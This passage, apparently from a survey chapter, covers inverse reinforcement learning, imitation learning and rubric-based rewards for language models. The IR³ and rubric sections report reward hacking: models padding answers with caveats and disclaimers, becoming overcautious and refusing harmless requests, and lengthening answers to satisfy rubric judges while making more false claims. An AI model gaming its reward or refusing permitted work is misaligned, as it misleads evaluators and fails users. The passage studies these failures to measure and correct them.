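Both rewards explain the original walk perfectly, but they lead to different behaviour once the wall is up. If the expert cared only about the office, a learner that inferred the other reward would sit in the café and achieve nothing the expert wanted.

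### Matching the experts instead of outdoing them

Abbeel and Ng found a way to do as well as the expert without knowing which reward is right. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, w·φ, which is also the form of a trait-based reward. The designer supplies the features but not the weights. A policy's feature expectations are the average discounted totals of each feature:

μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

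The policy's expected total reward is then w·μ(π). If the learner's feature expectations are within a distance ε of the expert's, and the sizes of the weights add up to at most 1, then

|w·μ(learner) − w·μ(expert)| ≤ ε

This holds for every such set of weights, including the expert's unknown ones.

Their program starts with an arbitrary policy. It looks for weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, trains a new policy to maximise that reward, and repeats. It stops when no weights give the expert a margin above ε. A mixture of the policies it has found then comes within ε of the expert's feature expectations. Abbeel and Ng prove that the process always ends, and that it is enough to observe

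m ≥ 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ)

runs by the expert, where k is the number of features and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. With 10 features, γ = 0.9, a 5 percent chance of failure and a permitted shortfall of 5 percent of the largest possible reward, that comes to about 48,000 runs. It is a worst-case figure, and fewer may be enough.

Matching avoids the most absurd result of rewarding traits, since a learner that matches the grandmasters in the invented chess example will give up its queen only about as often as they do. But if the only feature is the number of queen sacrifices, the learner can match the grandmasters by giving up its queen at random in one game in 100.

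Abbeel and Ng show that when the features miss part of the true reward, the learner's shortfall is at most proportional to the largest part they miss. If the list of features leaves out winning, the missing part may be nearly the whole reward, which would make this guarantee useless.

### Allowing for imperfect experts

Many different policies can match the same feature expectations. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the most random distribution of paths that still matches the experts' averages, so that the model adds no preferences of its own. When each action has a certain result, this gives

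P(path) = exp(θ·f)/Z

Here f counts the features along the path, θ contains the weights, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and a path worth one point more than another is about 2.7 times as likely. Experts can therefore make mistakes without ruling out the true reward, though mistakes that lose a lot of reward should be rare.

The program fits the weights by raising a weight when the experts show more of its feature than the model predicts, and lowering the weight when they show less. It stops when the predictions match what the experts show.

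Ziebart and colleagues applied this to 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using GPS records of more than 100,000 miles of driving. They described each route by 22 features: the miles on roads of each type, speed and number of lanes, and the number of turns of each kind. On 7,403 trips held back for testing, the model's most likely route shared 79 percent of its distance with the driver's, compared with 72 percent for a model built on the assumption that drivers wanted the fastest route. It got at least nine tenths of the route right on 53 percent of trips, compared with 43 percent for the fastest-route model.

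### The list of features is still a list

The taxi model can represent drivers' preferences only about the 22 features its designers chose. In an invented example, suppose drivers dislike parked cars and don't care how wide a street is, but all the narrow streets in the city have parked cars and none of the wide ones do. If parked cars lower a street's score by 2 points, the formula predicts that a driver choosing between a narrow street and an otherwise equal wide one takes the narrow one 12 percent of the time. A designer whose list includes width but not parking will find a weight of −2 on narrowness, and the model will fit perfectly. If the city then bans parking on narrow streets, drivers will choose them half the time, but the model will still predict 12 percent.

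Adding parking to the list is not enough, because if narrow streets and parked cars always occur together, the data determine only the sum of the two weights. The designer also needs data from a few narrow streets without parked cars. The same problem occurred with Tien and colleagues' robots, whose rewards were fitted by neural networks. These networks can use any pattern in the inputs, so many more correlates can affect the reward.

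### Does the expert want this, or is it a mistake?

Experts' behaviour depends on what they want and how well they pursue it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the second factor a planner, a rule that turns a reward function into a policy. They show that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour if the planner is unrestricted.

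A grandmaster who wanted to win and was good at choosing moves would play exactly the same games as a player who wanted to lose but was so confused that they always chose the worst move for that purpose. Watching more games or changing the rules would not show which goal a player had, because both explanations predict the same move in every situation.

Choosing the simpler of two explanations that fit equally well, as scientists usually do, does not work here, because the reversed explanation differs from the sensible one by only two minus signs. Some absurd explanations are probably simpler than the sensible one, such as that the expert wants nothing and just happens to behave this way, or wants only to do whatever they do in each situation. These explanations need little more than a description of the behaviour. Any explanation that fits must contain at least as much information as that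 description, since the behaviour follows from it.

A realistic account of a person must also describe their errors in detail. Armstrong and Mindermann mention experiments in which irrelevant numbers influenced how much people would pay, apparently with a larger effect for chocolate than for wine. They conjecture, but do not prove, that such details make the realistic account more complex than the absurd ones.

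"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" concludes that IRL needs "normative assumptions", which observation alone cannot supply. For successful performers such as chess grandmasters, it is easy to defend the assumption that they are trying to win. But a designer who already knows that has most of what IRL was supposed to find. IRL is more useful when the experts' broad aim is obvious but the designer doesn't know what trade-offs they make. For example, taxi drivers evidently want to reach the destination, but the designer may not know how many extra minutes they will accept to avoid a hard left turn.

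### How wrong can the assumptions be?

Most IRL programs assume that experts always act optimally, that they choose better actions more often, or that they maximise reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out how far experts can depart from these assumptions before IRL infers the wrong reward, even with unlimited data.

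The assumption that experts choose better actions more often usually takes this form:

P(action) ∝ exp(β · Q)

Q is the expected total reward if the expert takes the action and acts optimally afterwards, and β measures how consistently the expert picks good actions. Even if the expert doesn't fit this formula exactly, the inferred reward will have the right optimal policies as long as the expert sometimes tries every action and the most frequent actions in each state are the optimal ones. For the reward to also rank every pair of policies correctly, the expert must fit the formula exactly, though the designer can be wrong about β.

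Assuming that experts are always optimal is much riskier, because any departure from optimal behavior violates it. The assumption about unpredictability is somewhere between the two in risk.

A designer who makes these assumptions can still misjudge the experts' goal by being wrong about how much they discount the future. Suppose a young player takes 5 points now over a title three seasons away, and values each season at 0.7 times the one before. The choice makes sense if the title is worth less than 14.6 points. A designer who assumes a discount of 0.95 will conclude that the title is worth less than 5.8 points.

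A designer who is wrong about the consequences of actions has the same problem, and survivorship bias can cause that mistake. In the earlier example of 1,000 performers, a designer who learned the odds from the survivors would believe that the risk always paid 10. Performers who played safe would seem to have turned down a certain 10 for a one-in-ten chance of 10, so the designer would infer that they did not care much about winning.

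Skalse and Abate's standard is strict because it requires the inferred reward to have exactly the right optimal policies. They expect small errors about the discount or the odds to produce roughly the right policies, but did not analyse that case.

### More maps and worse runs

Watching experts in different circumstances removes some of the ambiguity. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can decide where every action leads can find the reward of all d states, to within ε, in a number of experiments proportional to log(d/ε). The experimenter first finds the best and worst states by making the expert choose between pairs. For every other state, the expert then chooses between staying there and taking a gamble between the best and the worst. If the expert is indifferent when the gamble has a 30 percent chance of the best state, the state is worth 0.3 on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).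 The experimenter can test many states at once. The scale is arbitrary, and an expert with no preferences could still choose as if they had some.

Few experimenters have that much control, so Amin and Singh also tested mazes in which they could change only the walls. One square in each 10-by-10 maze was worth 10 points, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, the best of more than 1,000 attempts to infer the reward was off by more than 5 points on at least one square.

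Cao, Cohen and Szpruch find that when experts act with a known kind of randomness, demonstrations under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can also identify the reward. All these results assume that the designer knows how the expert turns goals into actions, so they do not solve the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raised.

Comparisons between runs can rule out rewards that behaviour alone cannot. If a judge ranks run B above run A, a reward of zero everywhere predicts that ranking no better than a coin toss, and the reverse of the true reward predicts the wrong order. This requires trusting the judge, but that is often easier than modelling an expert's errors.

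Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) used rankings in T-REX, which they describe in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. They fitted a reward function so that

P(B is better than A) = exp(R_B)/(exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

where R_A and R_B are the total rewards of the two runs. For tests on Atari video games, the runs came from programs at different stages of training, so they included plenty of poor play. A new program trained on the fitted reward outscored the best of those runs in seven of eight games.

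A learner trained only to match its demonstrators is not trained to surpass them. T-REX can do better than its demonstrators because a ranking from bad to good shows which changes are improvements, and the learner can continue in the same direction. Continuing past the data also makes the method dangerous. When Tien and colleagues fitted rewards to ranked pairs in much the same way, their reaching robot learned to spin.

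### What do ice hockey players want?

Goals are so rare in ice hockey that they reveal little about most of what players do. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Team Sports*, Luo, Schulte and Poupart (2020) inferred a more detailed reward from 4.5 million recorded events in the National Hockey League, treating professional play as expert demonstrations. Because the two teams have opposing aims, the researchers inferred one side's reward while treating the other side as part of the environment, then swapped them. They combined the inferred reward with the reward for goals to estimate each action's value, and ranked players by the impact of their actions.

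The rankings correlated highly with standard measures of success and stayed consistent through a season. This is decent evidence for using them to compare players, but weak evidence that a team would improve by training on the inferred reward. If a habit is common among professionals and strongest in the best players, a reward for that habit would rank players well whether or not it helped anyone win. And because everyone in the data is a professional, a mistake the whole league makes would look like part of the goal.

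### Recovering what a language model was trained to want

With language models, researchers can sometimes check an inferred reward against the real one, the reward model that scored the answers in training. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) try to recover that reward by comparing the trained model's answers with those of the same model before that training.

Armstrong and Mindermann's problem is much smaller here, because engineers know how the training turned the reward into behaviour. Ideally, training with a KL penalty of strength β produces

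P(answer, after) = P(answer, before) · exp(R/β)/Z

so the reward is β times the logarithm of how much training raised an answer's probability, plus a constant for each prompt. Beigi and colleagues did not calculate this directly. They gave a smaller network one answer from the trained model and four from the earlier one, and taught it to pick out the trained model's answer. The score it learned to assign is the inferred reward.

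They tested this with five known reward models and a language model with 7 billion parameters. The rank correlation between inferred and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, and the two agreed on 84 to 88 percent of pairs of answers. Tien and colleagues' robots failed despite higher accuracy than that, so the next test matters more. Beigi and colleagues retrained the earlier model on the inferred reward. Another language model preferred the result to the original trained model 46 to 49 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no overall preference. Imitating the original trained model's answers reached only 38.5 percent in a separate comparison. A method that trains directly on pairs of answers, without a separate reward function, did slightly better than the inferred reward, at 49.6 percent.

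An explicit reward has the advantage that researchers can examine its parts. Beigi and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks another network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They looked for features that contributed an unusually large amount to the scores of known cases of reward hacking. In a model that had learned to write overlong answers, they found 22 such features, including ones for restating points and adding unnecessary caveats. In a model that had become overcautious, penalising the suspect features reduced refusals of harmless requests from 23.4 to 8.2 percent and slightly increased refusals of harmful requests, from 89.8 to 91.2 percent.

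The researchers needed roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of hacking to find the suspect features. The method recovers what training rewarded, including what it rewarded by mistake, and people still have to decide which parts are mistakes. It is therefore less useful against a kind of hacking that nobody has noticed.

### When does a goal transfer better than a list of traits?

Suppose, with invented numbers, that hockey players score on 10 percent of their shots from a certain spot, and that passing instead gives a team-mate an equally good shot half the time. A reward of 1 for each goal makes shooting worth 0.1 and passing worth 0.05. A reward of 0.1 for each shot gives the same values. Both rewards explain why players shoot, but a designer who arrives at the second through IRL has built a trait-based reward.

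The difference matters for a weaker player who scores from the spot only 2 percent of the time. This player should pass under the reward for goals but keep shooting under the reward for shots. Skalse and Abate show that none of the standard methods can guarantee the right behaviour once the consequences of actions change, even if the designer's assumptions about the expert are correct. A change in where the learner starts does not cause this problem.

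The designer could settle the matter by including weaker shooters in the data. If they pass from places where stronger players shoot, a reward for shots no longer fits. An inferred reward improves on a list of average traits when the data show experts changing their behaviour as circumstances change, and when the features include whatever they are adapting to. The list omits those changes. In the grid example, one day with the wall up would have shown whether the expert cared about the café. If the experts always work in the same conditions, IRL has little more information than the list contains, and it may reward features that only correlate with the goal.

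The learner must also be able to work out how to reach the goal. A novice surgeon already knows that the patient should recover but lacks technique, so inferring the goal from experts' operations would add nothing.

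## Is it safer to copy the experts than to reward their traits?

A novice surgeon who knows the goal but lacks technique can try to copy how experts operate. The simplest way for a program to copy experts is behavioural cloning, in which it trains on their recorded runs to predict the action they took in each situation.

### Why a copy has no reason to exaggerate

Suppose grandmasters give up their queen 1 percent of the time in a certain kind of position. If the learner does so with probability q, cloning typically scores it by

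0.01 · log q + 0.99 · log(1 − q)

which is highest at q = 0.01. A trait-based reward of 5 points per sacrifice averages 5q, which is highest at q = 1. Cloning also scores each kind of situation separately, so frequent sacrifices in positions with a forced mate do not encourage sacrifices elsewhere.

Copying removes most of the danger of optimising a trait too hard, because more training only brings the learner closer to what the experts did. But the learner can tell situations apart only by what it observes, and it will meet situations that do not appear in the experts' runs.

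### How small errors compound

Suppose a clone makes one mistake in every 1,000 steps while it is on the experts' path, and gets every step wrong after its first mistake. Over a run of 100 steps, it gets 4.9 steps wrong on average. Over 200 steps, it gets 18.8 wrong, nearly four times as many. If it could recover immediately after each mistake, the figures would be 0.1 and 0.2.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the general bound. If a clone errs with probability ε in the situations experts visit, and the penalty at each step is at most 1, then its total penalty over T steps can exceed the expert's by up to T²ε.

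One clone learned to steer in the racing game Super Tux Kart from a human expert's laps. More laps did not reduce its falls off the track, because they were very similar and did not show how to recover from mistakes. Another clone learned Super Mario Bros. from a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from well before them. The clone often got stuck right against an obstacle. Both experts were too good to supply the examples their clones needed, just as grandmasters' games lack queen blunders.

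Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The learner first trains on the expert's runs and then acts for itself. The expert says what they would have done in each situation the learner reached, and the learner retrains on all the answers collected so far. After 15 rounds of one lap each, the kart never fell off the track.

DAgger falls short of the expert by roughly uTε, where ε now measures errors in the situations the learner itself visits. The factor u is the most that one mistake can add to that shortfall if the expert takes over immediately. It is small for a car that can recover from a swerve. If one mistake can send the car off a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than cloning's.

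Asking the expert also requires the expert to be available, and it is hard to say how far you would have turned the wheel of a car you are not steering. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) argue in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* that designers can often avoid asking. If experts reach every situation the learner will reach, even if only rarely, designers can use a simulator to find where the learner tends to go, then give the experts' examples from those situations more weight in training. If the experts never reach some situations, designers may have to ask.

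### Why seeing more can make a copy worse

A copy can predict the experts' actions almost perfectly and still perform badly. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One is trained on images of the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. It learns to brake only when the light is on, so it does not brake for a pedestrian. The other is trained on the same images with the dashboard masked, so it has to learn when to brake from the pedestrian instead, and it drives well.

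The light is a good predictor because a driver who is braking in one frame is usually still braking in the next. If drivers start or stop braking once every 20 frames, a policy that repeats the previous action is right 95 percent of the time but wrong every time the driver needs to start or stop.

De Haan and colleagues tested the effect by showing some learners the expert's previous action in five tasks: driving a car up a hill, controlling a hopping robot, and playing three Atari games. In the Atari games, they printed a symbol for the action on the screen. All the learners predicted held-out expert actions with almost no error, but those shown the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others or never did. In Pong, the learner shown the previous action predicted the expert's actions better but scored lower.

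They also cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues, who trained networks to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V:

| | Network sees the car's recent path | Network does not |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting the expert (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

As with Tien and colleagues' robots, a designer who checked only predictions on unseen recordings would have chosen the worse driver.

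### Finding the real causes by experiment

De Haan and colleagues propose fixing this by finding out which inputs the expert responds to. The hopping robot task has 14 inputs, which gives 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possible sets. They train one network while hiding a random set of inputs each time, so that it can act on any set. Then they either ask the expert about situations where the network's actions differ most between sets, or let the network act using different sets and compare the total rewards. A regression estimates how much each input helps, which avoids trying every set.

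On the hill-climbing and hopping tasks, the method identified the right inputs and nearly closed the gap after tens of trial runs. It also closed the gap in two of the Atari games. Asking the expert helped on the first two tasks and took far fewer questions than DAgger, but it did not work for Atari.

Comparing rewards requires a measure of success, so that version is no longer pure imitation and is closer to a small randomised trial of each input. De Haan and colleagues also added the misleading input themselves and left more realistic tasks for later work.

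Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) added the same kind of search to a modern robot policy in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*. A simulated two-armed robot learned to pick up a red cube and pass it from one arm to the other while six irrelevant cubes lay nearby. When they removed the irrelevant cubes, the standard policy's performance dropped drastically. The version with the search did substantially better, and about as well as a standard policy trained on randomly varied scenes.

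Other repairs use different evidence about causes. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, vary the starting state of each run, which requires neither rewards nor further questions to the expert. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, record where experts look and train the learner to focus on the same parts of the image. The improvement over plain cloning was 179 percent larger than the next best method's in Atari games, and 76 percent larger in a driving simulator. Gaze is only a rough guide, though, because experts sometimes look at irrelevant things.

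### Is the cause confounding or feedback?

According to de Haan and colleagues, the previous situation and action confound the data because they influence both what the learner now sees and what the expert now does. Spencer and colleagues object that the learners in these experiments could observe all the variables. Given enough examples of every combination, including ones where the brake light is on but there is no reason to brake, a learner trained by cloning would learn to ignore the light.

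Spencer and colleagues blame cloning failures on limited data or an unsuitable network, made worse by feedback. For example, a driving clone brakes by mistake, which turns on the brake light, which makes it brake again, and soon it is in a situation the expert never visited. They report reasonable results when they repeated earlier experiments with stronger optimisation and different networks. On seven standard control tasks, clones trained on 25 expert runs came close to the expert in nearly every case. They accept that a hidden confounder would cause failure even with unlimited data.

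Feedback doesn't explain every failure. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot learning to make coffee with a cup that is always next to a bowl. The robot may learn to find the cup by looking at the bowl. If it does, it will fail when someone moves the bowl, even if it has made no mistakes of its own. Chen and colleagues' robot failed in the same way when the spare cubes disappeared. But more varied demonstrations would help in both cases, as Spencer and colleagues' account predicts.

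Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, conclude that the problem remains "a standing hazard of imitation learning" under either name. They study a small network that learns to correct a large robot model from the moments when a human operator takes over. Its training target is the operator's action minus the large model's action. They prove that if the small network also sees the large model's action, its task becomes equivalent to copying the operator from scratch, because it can cancel that action and substitute its own.

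More data does not remove this equivalence, but the harm from it still depends on the amount of data, mainly because a small network cannot learn the whole task from a few corrections. Hiding the large model's action solved the problem. With two hours of human data, the robot's success rate at inserting a plug into a socket rose from 10 to 53.3 percent.

### When the expert knows something the learner does not

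A hidden confounder is a more serious problem, because the learner cannot adjust for it. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, gives the example of airline tickets, whose prices and sales both rise during holidays. To use invented numbers, suppose half of all days are busy, the right price earns 10 and the wrong one earns 4, and an expert correctly charges high prices on busy days and low prices on quiet ones. A learner without access to the calendar will copy the expert by charging high prices on a random half of days. It shows the expert's trait of charging high prices as often as the expert does, but earns 7 on average instead of 10.

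Causal imitation theory asks when copying can work despite such gaps. Bareinboim and colleagues present a complete test, based on the causal diagram, for whether cloning can match the expert's performance. For a single decision, the learner needs a set of inputs Z such that

action ⊥ outcome | Z

once the arrows leading out of the action are removed from the diagram. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of". Any association that remains without those arrows comes from something that affects both the expert's choice and the result. If Z accounts for all of it, copying how the expert acts given Z produces the same average result. The ticket seller fails the test because the holiday affects both price and revenue and the learner cannot include it.

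A learner can sometimes use recent events, such as a run of busy days, to infer what the expert knew. But that history also contains the expert's previous actions, which the learner may simply repeat. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem.

Using more information can also hurt when some of it is misleading. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) describe a traveller choosing between two routes. The exposed route succeeds only in calm weather, and the sheltered one succeeds three quarters of the time in any weather. During the demonstrations the wind blows a quarter of the time, so both routes succeed equally often. The expert takes whichever route they are facing, which is the sheltered one two thirds of the time. The learner cannot see which way the expert faces, but has a compass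 that the wind deflects.

The compass helps to predict the expert's choice, so a clone learns to follow it. When the wind blows, the deflected compass points to the exposed route two thirds of the time. These are the success rates when the wind blows as often as before, and when it blows three quarters of the time:

| | Same wind | More wind |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 75% | 58% |
| Copy that ignores the compass | 75% | 58% |
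| Copy that follows the compass | 69% | 40% |

There is only one decision, so errors cannot compound, and the calculation assumes unlimited data. Many remedies for unfamiliar situations give some situations more weight in training, but Tagor and colleagues prove that doing so cannot fix the compass-following copy. The case settles part of the dispute by showing that confounding can ruin a copy without any feedback.

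Their experiments in simulated mazes show both problems. Wind or tremors disturb a sensor, and the disturbance changes after training. The table gives success rates in percent:

| | Ant robot, medium maze | Ant robot, large maze | Humanoid robot, medium maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 87.6 | 55.9 | 33.8 |
| Cloning, all inputs | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.4 |
| Cloning, selected inputs | 77.9 | 39.8 | 10.4 |
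| Causal SQIL, selected inputs | 90.7 | 45.0 | 24.7 |

Leaving out the misleading sensor made cloning work, but in longer mazes the clone still drifted off course. Causal SQIL reduces the drift by letting the learner practise. It gives a reward of 1 for each step in the experts' runs and 0 for each of the learner's own, so the learner tries to get back to where the experts went. Methods that used all the inputs did about as well as the others when the disturbance didn't change, so tests under the original conditions would not have revealed the problem. Tagor and colleagues built these mazes to contain confounding and gave their method the causal diagram, which a designer studying real experts would have to figure out.

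### Copying only the successful runs

A designer with a mixture of good and bad runs might copy only the good ones. A related method trains the learner to predict each action from the situation and the total reward, or return, that followed, then gives it a high return as the target when it acts. Both methods select partly for luck, which is survivorship bias again.

Suppose a safe action always pays 1. A risky one pays 2 with probability 0.3 and otherwise −2, so it averages −0.8. Every run that returned 2 was a gamble, so a learner asked for a return of 2 always gambles. Asked for 1, it always plays safe and does much better. By Bayes' rule, the learner's choices follow

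P(action | return) ∝ P(action) · P(return | action)

The last factor is the chance of getting exactly the requested return, and it ignores what happens the rest of the time.

Filtering has a similar effect. If half of 1,000 runs gamble, and the designer copies only the best of them:

| Runs copied | Share that gambled | Average result of the copy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 50% | 0.10 |
| Best 65% | 23% | 0.58 |
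| Best 50% | 30% | 0.46 |
| Best 15% | 100% | −0.80 |

Mild filtering helps because it removes the gambles that failed. Stricter filtering removes safe runs and keeps the lucky ones.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (*You Can't Count on Luck*, 2022) prove that a learner can reliably achieve what it is asked for only if the request carries no information about chance events in the environment. Their method groups similar runs and labels each run with its group's average return. Here it would label every gamble −0.8, including those that returned 2, so a learner asked for the highest label would play safe. In games including 2048 and Connect Four, the method achieved returns much closer to those requested than ordinary conditioning did.

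Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, show that asking for high returns can work when actions have nearly certain results. The data must also contain the requested return often enough, and the designer must know what return to ask for. When high returns are rare, even a little randomness can hurt performance, because luck may account for a large share of them. The method also has trouble combining the good first half of one run with the good second half of another.

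### A trait detector that retrains

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, uses a reward for resembling the experts but keeps changing it. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that a situation and action came from the experts and not the learner. It tries to maximise

E_expert[log D] + E_learner[log(1 − D)]

while the learner tries to make the same quantity small by acting in ways the discriminator mistakes for the experts'. With equal amounts of data from each, the best estimate is

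D = p_expert / (p_expert + p_learner)

where each p is how often that party visits the situation and takes the action.

The discriminator in effect detects traits. If grandmasters sacrifice their queen in 1 percent of some set of positions and the learner does so in 20 percent, the discriminator's output D for a sacrifice is about 0.05, so the learner earns little by it. If the learner almost never sacrifices its queen, D is close to 1 and a sacrifice earns a lot. D reaches its balance point of 0.5 when the learner sacrifices as often as the experts. A fixed reward for sacrifices has no balance point, because it stays the same however often the learner makes them.

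The learner also practises in its own environment, so training can correct it when it drifts. This takes a lot of practice. GAIL needed about 1,500 runs to match the repaired clones on de Haan and colleagues' hopping task. It did no better than chance on their Atari games. The discriminator can also reward the learner for resembling the experts in the wrong ways. GAIL never succeeded in Tagor and colleagues' mazes with the misleading sensor. Without the sensor, it succeeded 74 percent of the time in the medium ant maze but only 7 percent in the large one.

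### Can a copy beat its model?

Copying alone does not make a learner better than its experts, except that it can remove some of their random errors. Suppose experts play the best move 80 percent of the time and spread their mistakes across several other moves. A learner that always plays their most common move will always be right. But if most experts make the same mistake, the learner will make it every time.

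In Tagor and colleagues' route example, a copy that always takes the expert's more common route succeeds 75 percent of the time in the stronger wind, compared with 58 percent for the expert. The copy does better only because the expert's more common route was the sheltered one. If it had been the exposed one, the copy would succeed 25 percent of the time and the expert 42 percent.

To improve reliably, a learner needs some information about which results are better. According to Bareinboim and colleagues, inverse reinforcement learning can produce a policy that consistently outperforms the expert if the designer knows something about the form of the unknown reward. AlphaStar, which began as a copy of human players, got the information it needed from wins and losses.

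## What happens when language models are rewarded for the traits of good answers?

A language model can learn from maths problems much as AlphaStar learned from games, because a program can check the answer. A reply to a parent who writes "My baby has a fever" can't be checked this way, so for such questions many developers now use rubrics, which are checklists of what a good answer contains. A second language model, the judge, scores each answer against the rubric.

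### From a good answer to a checklist

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, start with a question and a reference answer written by an expert or a stronger model. Another model turns the reference answer into a list of criteria, seven or eight on average, and labels each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the judge finds satisfied:

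R = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Here c is 1 if the answer meets a criterion and 0 otherwise. The weight is 1 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one, and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall.

One question is how much sodium bicarbonate a man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but correcting the acidity too fast is risky, so the reference answer recommends about 150. An answer that applies the formula, cites the patient's data, mentions the risk of overcorrection and then recommends the full 780 anyway earns 2.6 of the rubric's 5.3 points, or 0.49. An answer that only recommends about 150 earns at most 0.36.

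Gunjal and colleagues got their best results by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall score, instead of using this sum. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way and compared it with one trained on overall scores from a judge that had no rubric. The rubric model scored up to 31 percent higher, in relative terms, on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. It scored 7 percent higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

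Rubrics had a smaller advantage over a judge that could see the reference answer. In a follow-up experiment on HealthBench, training with no rubric or reference answer gave a score of 23.9 percent, a judge with the reference answer gave 31.7, and rubrics drawn from reference answers gave 35.9. Physician-written rubrics did about as well, at 34.8. HealthBench scores answers by rubric, so a model that had only learned to satisfy checklists would also do well on it. The gain on the multiple-choice test is harder to explain that way.

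Removing all the pitfalls from the rubrics made no difference to the score. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that a model has trouble writing useful pitfalls because it would need to anticipate how answers go wrong. A good reference answer helps little with this because it contains few mistakes, just as grandmasters' games contain few bad queen sacrifices.

### Longer answers with more mistakes

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on medical and science rubrics and had three stronger models evaluate the results. Some of the failures they found came from judging errors. When a weaker model judged the medical answers, the evaluators unanimously rejected 39 percent of the newly credited criteria early in training and 65 percent by the end. The judge often gave credit to answers that met only half of a two-part criterion,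 only implied a required claim, or were only roughly on topic. With a better judge, the rejection rate stayed between 15 and 21 percent.

The better judge did not solve the whole problem. When the evaluators used the rubric, they preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of medical prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4 percent. These are their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7:

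| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to what the rubrics reward. About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight was for including something in the answer, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting, while under 9 percent was for being correct or leaving something out. During training, the share of the inclusion criteria that answers met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share of the other criteria they met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. The largest rise, from 25.6 to 60.4 percent, was for safety disclaimers, which a model can add to almost any medical answer. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

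The longer answers contained more false claims, mainly because they contained more claims. Across the stages of training, answers to the same prompt that met more of the "contain this" criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to make more false claims (0.20). The proportion of claims that were false had almost no correlation with the number of these criteria met (−0.01). If one claim in ten is false, an answer with 10 claims has one error and an answer with 28 has about three. A reward for each correct fact, with almost no penalty for a wrong one, favors the longer answer.

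Pooling all the prompts would have hidden this. Hard prompts lead to both more errors and lower rubric scores, so in the pooled data, meeting more criteria seemed to have no effect on errors or even to reduce them. Prompt difficulty is a confounder, as skill was for the surgeons, and comparing answers to the same prompt controls for it.

The evaluators were also language models, and their instructions may have disadvantaged the trained model. They were instructed to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, accurate answer. This is a reasonable standard for medical advice, but a judge without those instructions might have scored the long answers higher. Mahmoud and colleagues also did not retrain a model on a more balanced rubric, so they describe their evidence about the cause as correlational.

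### Is the list wrong, or the way it is added up?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports the same reversal in medicine and attributes it to the weighted sum. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model and measured its coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the model's score on HealthBench's detailed rubrics, which resemble the ones used in training. Appropriateness is its score on separate criteria written by physicians, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

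Two judges then compared answers without seeing any rubric. The table shows how often each preferred the untrained model, leaving out ties and inconsistent verdicts:

| | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 66% | 94% |
| Science | 1% | 90% |
| Dialogue | 24% | 45% |
| Writing | 0% | 1% |

Rubric training evidently made the model a better writer. In science, the trained model's answers were more complete but less focused, and the judges disagreed about whether that was an improvement.

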